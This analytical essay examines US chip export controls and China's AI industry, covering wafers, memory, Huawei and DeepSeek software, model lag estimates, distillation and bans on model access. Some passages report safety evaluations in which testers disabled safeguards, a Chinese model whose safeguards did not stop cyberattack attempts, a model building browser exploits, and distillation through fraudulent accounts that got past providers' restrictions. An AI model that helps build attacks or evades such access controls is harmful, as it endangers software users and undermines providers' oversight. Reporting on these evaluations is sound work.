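Estimates of how many advanced wafers China makes also differ widely. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or below by the end of 2025, and 60,000 in 2026. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (February 2026) cited a Nikkei report that the whole country was making fewer than 20,000, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. Part of the gap may be the difference between capacity and actual output.

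Even the lower figure should be enough for Huawei's AI chips. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, each needing two working pieces of silicon, or 2.14 million in total. A standard wafer holds about 140 pieces of that size, and about 50 of them work at a 35% yield. Huawei would need roughly 3,600 wafers a month at that yield, or 6,200 at 20%. Phones and other designers' chips need wafers too, but the main shortage in 2026 seems to be elsewhere.

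SMIC's longer-term problem is density. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next chips, and Epoch AI expects SMIC's next version to be only 20% denser. Huawei is trying to increase density by stacking one layer of circuits on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding, and reports a 54% gain in its 2026 phone chip. China can still import most of the tools needed for stacking, but AI chips are harder to stack because they are larger and run much hotter than phone chips. Huawei's first Ascend AI chip to use the technique is due in 2030. Nvidia plans to stack its own, denser circuits in 2028, so Huawei would probably have had to learn stacking even without the controls, though they have given it a stronger reason to work on it.

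### Memory runs short

In 2023 China still had to buy its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) abroad. Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million stacks by the time the United States banned the sales in December 2024. Huawei's 910C AI chip needs eight stacks of the kind they bought, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026.

The table shows how Epoch AI expects Huawei to get memory for its 2026 chips. The smuggling figures are speculative because they are based on unusual jumps in revenue at two of Samsung's distributors.

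| Chip | Number made in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower standard memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of these chips use foreign memory. They account for more than two-fifths of the computing power because they include the 910C, the fastest chip in the table. Only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM.

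Huawei designed its 950 chips around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A model answers a question in two stages: it processes the prompt, then generates the reply a word or so at a time. The first stage takes a lot of arithmetic, while the second depends more on fast memory. The 950PR is built for the first stage and can use slower memory, which leaves the scarce HBM for the 950DT, built for the second. Huawei might not have divided the work this way if it could have bought all the HBM it wanted.

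China's main memory maker, CXMT, is expanding quickly. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecasts that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Even so, chips with Chinese HBM would give Huawei only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Huawei's total should be higher, because this figure excludes chips like the 950PR and those made with smuggled memory. On very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

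### Chipmaking equipment

Before the controls, Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC supplied about 10% to 15% of the equipment that China's chip factories bought. Shivakumar and his co-authors report that the toolmakers' share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, and reached 40% in machines for etching wafers and depositing thin films. They think that most of these sales were for older kinds of chip.

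Part of the rise in the domestic share may come from a fall in foreign sales. In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Gregory Allen shows that Chinese chipmakers rushed to buy foreign machines before the rules could tighten. By July 2024, ASML's chief executive was saying that they had bought more than they could put to use. If factories spend $37.5 billion on foreign machines and $12.5 billion on Chinese ones, for example, the domestic share is 25%. If foreign purchases then fall to $30 billion, Chinese sales have to grow by only 29% for the share to reach 35%.

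The sources also probably measure the share differently. Allen's own figure for 2023 is 9.6%, and he cites an outside estimate of 15%. A jump from either to 25% in a single year would be surprising. Shivakumar and his co-authors add that 35% beats a government target of 30% for 2025. But in the 2015 plan that Allen quotes, the 30% target applied to equipment for 14- to 20-nanometre chips. The 35% is a share of the whole market, made up largely of machines for older chips, so it doesn't show that China met the target.

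Lithography remains the main bottleneck. According to heise, China's own machines are good enough for 28-nanometre chips, several generations behind what SMIC makes with ASML machines. The 2015 plan called for Chinese EUV machines before 2030, and scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly built one with help from former ASML engineers and parts from old ASML machines. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese versions to be ready until after 2030, which seems reasonable, because manufacturing such machines in numbers and keeping them running day and night is much harder than assembling one from another company's parts.

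### Software, and DeepSeek's move to Ascend

Most AI programs run on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Huawei released its own equivalent, CANN, in 2018, but few developers had much reason to learn it. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, with help from Huawei engineers. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

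The two companies have since made progress with running finished models. On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its programming tools. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes the relationship as a trade in which Huawei supplies chips that DeepSeek can't get in sufficient numbers elsewhere, and DeepSeek supplies the expertise to make them useful. On 1 December DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950 (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). DeepSeek says this system already handles large amounts of traffic from real users.

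DeepSeek's performance figures are good, but they mostly reflect text the system had already processed. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix, reports that prompts average about 98,000 tokens (pieces of words) and that replies typically begin after 0.28 seconds. Each chip processes nearly 930,000 prompt tokens a second, but the system had processed and stored 97.2% of that text during earlier requests. On new text, the rate is about 26,000 tokens a second, and an average prompt contains fewer than 3,000 new tokens. Storing earlier work is normal practice, and DeepSeek discloses it, but comparing the larger figure with an Nvidia chip's speed on new text would be misleading.

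Analysts disagree about how good Huawei's AI chip software is now. Shan and Patel call the Ascend ecosystem "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI considers CANN, Huawei's software platform, years behind Nvidia's CUDA. Both could be right. DeepSeek has some of the best engineers in the industry and can tune its code for one model and one chip, but an ordinary company that wants to run any model, or train a new one, needs software that works without such tuning.

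Software is the stage with the best evidence that the controls backfire. DeepSeek's engineers would probably not have spent months writing code for Huawei's Ascend chips if they could have bought as many Nvidia chips as they wanted. Every fault they find helps Huawei improve its software and its next chip, and other Chinese developers can now use their code for free.

### Would this have happened anyway?

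Shivakumar and his co-authors think the controls achieved what decades of Chinese industrial policy could not. Since 2014 Beijing has put an estimated $150 billion of public money into chips. It wanted Chinese firms to supply 70% of the country's chips by the end of 2025, but they supplied about 30%. Buyers kept choosing better foreign products until the controls made supplies unreliable. TrendForce projects that Chinese suppliers will have half of the domestic AI chip market in 2026.

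Allen agrees that American actions made Chinese leaders and companies more eager to replace foreign technology, but he doubts that this made them replace it faster. China's localisation targets date from 2015, and it had a plan for self-sufficiency in chips as early as 2006. Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the main controls. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very rapidly after 2015, and the growth slowed somewhat after 2021. China also came to dominate solar panels and built a very competitive electric car industry without export controls to spur it.

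Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Solar panels and electric cars show that Chinese industries can catch up without an embargo, but an embargo could speed up an industry whose customers are reluctant to buy from it. Research spending that starts from almost nothing can't keep growing at the same percentage rate for long. Allen's data end in 2024, before the latest jump in the toolmakers' market share.

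The other side has weak points too. Shivakumar and his co-authors point out that China's chip output fell by 9.8% in 2022, after the controls began. But the controls began only in October, so they can't explain much of that year's fall. More importantly, Chinese firms can gain share in their home market without improving their products.

Allen's best example arguably supports his opponents. In April 2018 the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, from American chips. The following year the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its factories. The work occupied more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers. No significant US controls applied to YMTC at the time, so it was acting out of fear. It probably wouldn't have made such an effort without the ZTE case, which makes the campaign an effect of American policy.

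Allen suggests that the early controls, from 2018 to 2020, gave China a motive to replace foreign equipment while leaving it free to buy parts and hire experts from abroad. The rules of 2022 and 2023 strengthened that motive slightly but cut off much of the foreign help. He presents this as only one plausible reading of the data, but it fits well with how each part of the industry has developed. China has moved fastest where the main obstacle was customers' reluctance to buy Chinese products, as with AI chip designs, the software for them and tools for making older chips. It is still far behind in lithography and advanced memory, where the obstacle is technical and demand for Chinese products helps little.

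YMTC's later history supports the same conclusion. Allen lists the type of storage memory it makes among the areas where US controls reversed Chinese progress, though he is unsure how long the setback will last. The controls probably did speed up China's switch to domestic products, but much of what it switched to is worse than what it would otherwise have bought.

### Beijing's own restrictions

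Chinese officials began discouraging purchases of American AI chips soon after Washington started allowing them again. In the summer of 2025 they questioned Nvidia about the security of the H20 and urged companies to avoid it. When President Trump approved the H200 that December, Beijing kept it out too.

Beijing relented a little in July 2026, telling Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some H200s if they said how many they wanted and why, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). The total might be under 200,000. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) quotes analysts who thought the aim was to ease a shortage of training chips for now, with self-sufficiency still the long-term goal. *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000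 by August. Each company had US permission to buy more, thought to be up to 100,000 chips in total, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

The figure of 600,000 H200s held up in Hong Kong may be too high. It comes from two people familiar with the matter, cited in a Reuters story that AsiaOne carried as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $25,000 each, that would pay for about 96,000 chips. The rest may be orders that Nvidia hasn't yet counted as sales, but nobody has explained the difference.

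This policy is expensive for Chinese developers. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. Beijing seems to be trying to limit the damage by allowing in some Nvidia chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, while telling companies to run their models on Chinese ones. That gives Huawei and its Chinese rivals the part of the market they can serve best.

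The protected market is therefore now partly China's choice, although the American controls probably influenced that choice. For seven years before October 2022, Beijing had localisation targets but still let its internet companies buy Nvidia's AI chips freely. If the targets alone had led Beijing to restrict those purchases, it should have done so earlier. But Chinese chips were much weaker then, so a ban would have hurt China more. Even without the American controls, Beijing might have protected its chipmakers once they had something to sell, as many governments do with young industries.

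### Would selling more American chips slow the switch?

Jensen Huang has long argued that selling chips to China would keep Chinese customers dependent on American technology. *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026) contrasts this with the view of some American lawmakers that Nvidia's best chips could speed up China's development of AI for weapons and intelligence. Allen argues that sales would not change China's plans. If the United States offered China nuclear submarines, he says, China would buy and copy them but keep paying for its own submarine industry, because it could never count on the sales continuing.

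The analogy is stronger for governments than for companies. Only governments buy submarines, but ByteDance and Alibaba choose chips on price and performance when Beijing lets them. If they could buy every Nvidia chip they wanted, Huawei would have fewer customers and DeepSeek's engineers would have less reason to write code for Ascend chips. In a free market, Huang would probably be right that selling Nvidia chips to China slows the switch to Chinese ones, at least for software.

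But China isn't offering a free market, and the long waits for new chips that Kok and colleagues report suggest that Huawei is currently limited by supply. A Chinese company that buys 10,000 H200s while it waits for Ascends doesn't reduce Huawei's sales, because Huawei would still sell every chip it could make. More American sales would mostly give Chinese developers more computing power and do little to hold back Chinese chipmakers. That could change if Chinese output catches up with demand, but by then Beijing would have even less reason to let foreign chips in.

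Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker card that needs no special permission from Washington. The order is worth over $35 billion at list price. A similar Nvidia card is the closest match to Huawei's Ascend 950PR, and the three companies ordered four times as many cards as the number of 950PRs Huawei planned to ship in 2026. So China's largest internet companies still want Nvidia's chips even for the work that Beijing wants to reserve for Chinese ones. If Beijing lets all the cards in, they could take customers from Huawei once Huawei has chips to spare, but if Beijing blocks them, Washington's willingness to sell will have made little difference.

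Selling more chipmaking equipment would involve a different trade-off. Chinese toolmakers would lose orders to better foreign machines, so China would take longer to replace those machines with its own. But SMIC and CXMT would be able to make more and better chips, with help from the foreign suppliers' engineers. Washington can slow China's progress in making machines or in making chips, but a policy that slows one will tend to speed up the other.

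## Have Chinese AI models fallen behind because of the controls?

The best Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by roughly two to eight months, depending on who tests them and how. A shortage of chips probably explains part of that gap. The controls account for less of it, perhaps two or three months, because Chinese developers would have had less computing power than American ones even without the controls.

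### How far behind are they?

At the start of December 2026, the strongest Chinese model that anyone could download was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured its lag with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

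A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, but only 52 days on 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to the model (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The same model on the same index can therefore be seven weeks or three months behind, depending on the date used.

Raschka compared open-weight models with closed ones. This is nearly the same as comparing China with the United States, because the leading Chinese developers mostly publish their weights and the leading American ones don't. But the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can afford, so a developer can fall six months behind for reasons other than export controls.

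Other measures vary widely. Epoch AI combines many tests into a general index, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index from Artificial Analysis. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), ran its own tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Two more estimates cover only cybersecurity, meaning the ability to find and exploit flaws in software. They are *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for Epoch AI.

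| Source | Abilities tested | Models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
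| Barry | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is 2.2 months behind in one row and eight in another, mainly because CAISI used different tests. CAISI treated models as students and tasks as exam questions, and worked out the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task from the pattern of right and wrong answers:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

P is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

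DeepSeek's model nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on well-known public tests. It scored 97% against GPT-5.5's 100% on competition mathematics problems, and 90% against 96% on graduate-level science questions. It did much worse on two tests whose questions are not public, scoring 44% against 78% at rewriting programs in another language and 46% against 79% on abstract puzzles. Across all fields, GPT-5.5 had more than 12 times the odds of solving a given task. On the tests DeepSeek chose, its model had appeared only about two months behind.

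*How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern in 17 tests, with open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. A developer can tune a model for a public test, and the questions can end up in its training data by accident. Both can raise American models' scores too, but the difference between public and private results suggests that they raise open-weight models' scores more. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls, so some readers may question its choice of tests. But it chose them before seeing the results, and I would trust private tests over public ones whoever ran them.

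CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, also tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models had to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Kimi scored 32%, and The Decoder gives an average of 76% for the leading American models. Those models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi never did. In a simulated company network, Kimi completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

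The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which the public can't do. Kimi's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, so for an ordinary attacker, the gap between Chinese and American models is smaller than the gap in these scores. A model six months behind can also do a lot of damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

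### Has the gap grown or shrunk?

Several measures show the gap shrinking while the controls tightened. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the lag at almost ten months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and at 2 to 3.5 months by the middle of 2026. In cybersecurity, AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and the later lag shown in the table is shorter. Bloomberg Intelligence, which compares scores, found that Chinese models were 6% behind in June 2026, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

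Other measures suggest that the gap has widened. Epoch AI's average has gone from three months in an earlier estimate to four, and *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. But a different index has the gap at its widest less than a month earlier, when DeepSeek released V3. R1 was trained to reason at length before answering, which helps much more with mathematics and puzzles than with other things, so the result depends on how many such questions an index contains. Comparing models across years on a single set of tests can also mislead, because old tests become too easy to separate new models, and new tests are too hard to separate old ones.

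Chinese models have probably not fallen much further behind since 2022. That counts against the idea that the controls would steadily push them out of contention. But the controls may still have had an effect, because Chinese models might have caught up without them.

### What the tests leave out

All these comparisons use publicly available models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If American companies hold back their best models longer than Chinese companies do, the true gap is longer by that difference.

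Measuring the gap between Chinese and American models in months can also hide changes in the gap in ability. When American models start improving faster, a Chinese model that stays three months behind falls further behind in ability. Policymakers who care about a military or scientific lead should probably care more about the difference in ability than the number of months.

Chinese models do better on cost, although their advantage is smaller than people often assume. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price, on tasks that both could solve. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven tests, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much per word as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but Willison points out that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same as Kimi. Prices also depend on how much profit a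 company wants to make, so they are only a rough guide to how efficiently its models run.

The capacity to serve users is probably the most important thing that model tests leave out, since a test needs only a few copies of a model but a popular product needs hundreds of thousands of chips. Chinese developers can get around part of this problem by publishing their models' weights, which lets foreign companies run the models on their own chips. CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on Nvidia H200s and B200s, which Chinese companies would struggle to buy. But when a foreign company runs the model, it collects most of the revenue.

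### From fewer chips to months of delay

A simple calculation shows how large a gap to expect from a shortage of chips. Effective compute is the amount of computing power a developer has, multiplied by how efficiently its methods use it. Suppose that effective compute grows by a factor of g each year for everyone, and that a Chinese developer has R times less than an American one. The Chinese developer reaches the American's current level once its own effective compute has grown R-fold, which takes:

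Delay in months = 12 × ln R ÷ ln g

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that better algorithms alone make AI development about six times more efficient each year, so g = 6. If hardware also grows threefold a year, slightly above the 2.5-fold growth in new capacity that Epoch AI measured, then g = 18.

A reasonable value of R for a single company is 10. One estimate is that OpenAI has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. If so, a Chinese developer with a tenth of the country's chips has a tenth of OpenAI's compute. The table also gives the delay for three other values of R, calculated from the estimates of China's computing power.

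| Comparison | R | Delay at g = 6 | Delay at g = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and a large Chinese developer | 10 | 15 months | 10 months |
| Chips located in the United States and in China | 7.2 | 13 months | 8 months |
| American chips and all those Chinese developers can use | 5.1 | 11 months | 7 months |
| China without the controls and with them | 1.5 | 3 months | 2 months |

Only the last row isolates the effect of the controls. It is based on the assumption that Chinese developers would have had 4.3 million H100-equivalents without the controls, instead of 2.8 million. The other rows also reflect the other reasons American companies have more chips, above all their much larger revenue. Because the estimates of China's compute are so rough, the delay in the last row could be anything from zero to almost six months. Rhodium Group thinks a full crackdown on renting, smuggling and H200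 sales would halve the compute that Chinese developers have now. If it did, the formula gives a further delay of three to five months.

The other rows may leave something to explain, depending on which measure of the gap is right. If Chinese models are eight months behind, as CAISI found, the gap is about what the formula predicts from the location of the world's chips at g = 18. If they are three months behind, they are doing far better than expected from their chips. To be only three months behind, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would need methods about five times as efficient as the rival's at g = 18, and more than six times as efficient at g = 6.

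The chips that Chinese firms smuggle or rent abroad explain a little of the difference. Counting them lowers R from about 7 to about 5, which shortens the delay by one or two months.

Smaller training runs may explain more. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the best in the world. Outsiders had usually assumed the number was higher. About 32,000 H100s could do that many operations in three months at 40% of their top speed. Those chips equal around 1% of the compute that Chinese developers can use, and less than half of what Huawei's data centre in Horinger contains. A big Chinese company therefore has enough compute for a training run of this size, and the ratio of total chips exaggerates its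 disadvantage.

But developers need compute to test ideas, most of which fail, as well as for the final training run, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The formula assumes that both sides always have the same methods. If fewer experiments mean fewer discoveries, a chip shortage does more harm than the table shows, and the harm builds up over time. A company can also protect its research by serving fewer users, but the shortage then lowers its revenue instead of its test scores.

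### What DeepSeek did with the chips it had

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, which many people took for the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying 2.79 million hours of H800 time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It covers the main training run, further training to handle longer texts, and final tuning. It excludes earlier research and trial runs, as the report states, and also salaries and the price of the chips. The cluster's 2,048 H800s would have cost about $50 million at the H100's price.

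The run itself was still very cheap for such a good model. It used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of Kaplan's upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. V3 was well behind the best American models when it came out, and the usual yearly gains in efficiency alone would have made it cheaper to train than an equally good American model from months earlier.

DeepSeek built R1, the model that startled investors, by further training V3. The company later reported in *Nature* that this additional training cost $294,000 and used 512 H800 chips, and that it had run preparatory experiments on older A100s. Nvidia could legally sell the A100 to China until 2022 and the H800 until 2023.

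DeepSeek's staff have been fairly open about the shortage. In the 2024 interview where he complained about chip bans, Liang Wenfeng estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training methods and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. By the formula above, a fourfold disadvantage equals a lag of six to nine months. A year and a half later, DeepSeek acknowledged in its V3.2 paper that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute.

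Liang's estimate is some evidence against the view that scarcity had made Chinese developers unusually efficient. Almost two years after the first chip controls, Liang, the head of the company best known for efficiency, thought China's methods were worse. DeepSeek improved its methods a lot in the following months, partly by catching up and partly by innovating.

### Did scarcity make Chinese developers more efficient?

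The clearest evidence that the controls led to new engineering work is DeepSeek's response to the H800's slower connections. The H800's links to other chips carry 400 gigabytes a second, compared with the H100's 900. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes how DeepSeek's engineers designed around this limit. They avoided a common technique that splits each calculation among several chips, because it needs constant communication between them. V3 also consists of many specialised parts, called experts, and uses only a few for each word, so the engineers limited how many groups of chips each word's data could travel to. Much of this work made up for the slower links and would have been less useful to someone with ordinary H100s.

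The broader methods behind V3 are harder to credit to the controls. Google researchers were building large mixture-of-experts models years before the controls began in 2022. Even American developers with plenty of chips save money by using less compute. Kaplan says better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in ability. If efficiency improves sixfold a year across the field, most of China's improvement would presumably have happened without the controls.

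*U.S. Policies Unintentionally Accelerated China's Open AI Ecosystems* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to measure the effect of the controls. It argues that they made open-weight models more attractive in China, because nobody can cut off access to a model that a developer has already downloaded. Jin and colleagues counted how often programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, copied, or "forked," software projects in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

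After these events, programmers whom Jin and colleagues associate with China made 0.143 more forks (copies) per week of each project related to language models, or one extra copy every seven weeks. Programmers they associate with the United States made 0.012 more per week. Jin and colleagues also used projects unrelated to language models as a comparison.

The weakest part of the study is how it tells the two countries apart. Jin and colleagues had no record of where programmers were, so they counted every fork made up to hour 17 as Chinese and every later one as American. The Chinese category covers three-quarters of the day. Because GitHub records time in UTC, it includes the whole European working day and the morning in New York. An increase in forks from Germany or India would count as Chinese. A burst of activity spread evenly over the day would make the Chinese figure three times the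 American one, so this problem alone doesn't produce a twelvefold difference. But the study can't show that the extra forks came from China.

Other events could also have caused the increase. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after the last of the four rules, and a strong new Chinese model would lead programmers to copy related projects even without those rules. The CHIPS Act mainly subsidised American factories, so it isn't obvious why it would have the same effect as an export ban.

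Jin and colleagues also counted research papers on ways to use less compute, such as shrinking models or reducing the memory they need. After the third quarter of 2022, the number from China rose relative to the number from the United States. They describe this as a change in research emphasis, but they compared the number of efficiency papers, not their share of each country's AI research. For example, if both countries start at 1,000 AI papers a quarter and always devote 10% to efficiency, growth to 2,000 papers in China and 1,500 in the United States would put China 50 efficiency papers ahead. Jin and colleagues report that Chinese AI research did grow faster than American research over this period, so some of the increase probably comes from that growth.

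China also supported open-source software before the chip controls. Its 2021 five-year plan promoted it, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that both governments had backed open-source AI by the time the controls began. Chinese companies also had commercial reasons to publish their weights. Giving a model away is a cheap way for a little-known company to win users abroad, and the company loses fewer sales by doing so if it doesn't have the chips to serve many customers. That last reason does stem from the controls, but counting forks can't separate its effect from those of the others.

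Despite their paper's title, Jin and colleagues mostly write that their results are "consistent with" an effect of the controls, and the evidence supports little more than that. Scarcity very likely changed what some Chinese engineers worked on. There is much less evidence that it made Chinese AI more efficient than it would otherwise have been, and Kaplan's figures weaken one argument that it did. People often compared Chinese developers' published training runs with guesses about American ones and inferred that the Chinese developers were extraordinarily efficient, but some of those guesses were too high.

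### Learning from American models

A developer can also save compute by training its model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. It gets some of the benefit of experiments the better model's owner paid for, while paying only for the answers. American companies forbid this in their terms of use. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed only about 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek.

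The dispute over distillation grew in the autumn. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes how three American security agencies took up the issue, Anthropic repeated its complaints and OpenAI published its first report on its efforts to stop distillation. Over the same two months, Chinese companies released few leading models, which some people took as proof that they depended on copying. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the gap between the best open-weight and closed models on Artificial Analysis's main index fell from 12 points to 3. 佘 considers this the most direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation.

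It is a fair reply to the extreme version of the claim, but it doesn't show that distillation is unimportant. Moonshot could have collected answers before the defences improved, or found ways around them. Moonshot says that Kimi K3 improved because of original changes to its architecture, and 佘 lists several. But a developer can design a new architecture and still use distillation to train the model. Two months with few releases are equally weak evidence for the other side, since releases come in bursts.

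If distillation matters a lot, Chinese models should be weakest at tasks that American models refuse to do for the public, because the American models' answers would contain few examples to learn from. Kimi K3's poor results in cyberattacks fit this prediction, and The Decoder raises distillation as a possible explanation, but Moonshot may simply have spent less effort on hacking. Distillation should also keep Chinese models a few months behind however good they become, because nobody can copy a model before its owner releases it.

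Chip controls do almost nothing to prevent Chinese developers from learning from the outputs of American models. When an American company spends billions of dollars on compute and sells access to the resulting model, it also sells some of what it learned, and a developer in China needs only an account to buy it.

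## What do bans on AI models, and AI laws in general, do to Chinese developers?

Bans on AI models have probably done Chinese developers little harm, and some have brought them customers. When American companies refuse to serve China, Chinese developers lose a useful tool but face less competition there. Foreign limits on Chinese models mostly cover government staff, and no government can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Beijing's own barriers to foreign AI services have probably helped Chinese developers more than any foreign ban. The effect of general AI laws is harder to judge because there is very little data.

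### Denying American models to China

Beijing blocked ChatGPT early on, but Chinese programmers could still connect their software to OpenAI's models through its application programming interface (API). An industry insider told the South China Morning Post that a number of Chinese start-ups had built apps this way. China wasn't among the 188 countries and regions that OpenAI supported, but the company had enforced its limits only lightly, according to the newsletter *OpenAI Blocks China, Tests for Human-Level Models, Music Industry Sues AI Startups*. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers that it would block API traffic from unsupported places starting on 9 July, though no government had forced it to, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*.

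Chinese rivals began courting the stranded customers almost at once. Yicai Global's *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap* reports that nearly ten developers besides Alibaba offered discounted help with switching. The start-up Zhipu made the most generous offer, 150 million free tokens, according to TechNode's *Chinese AI firms try to win over OpenAI users with special offers* (2024). This was cheap advertising, since 150 million tokens cost $375 at the price OpenAI charged for GPT-4o input later that year.

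Anthropic didn't serve China either, but Chinese companies could still buy access through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed that route in September by barring any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in places Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic's reasons were that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and help the intelligence services, and that Chinese-owned customers could use Claude to build competing models. The change could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). Zhipu again offered to help users switch, this time within hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*.

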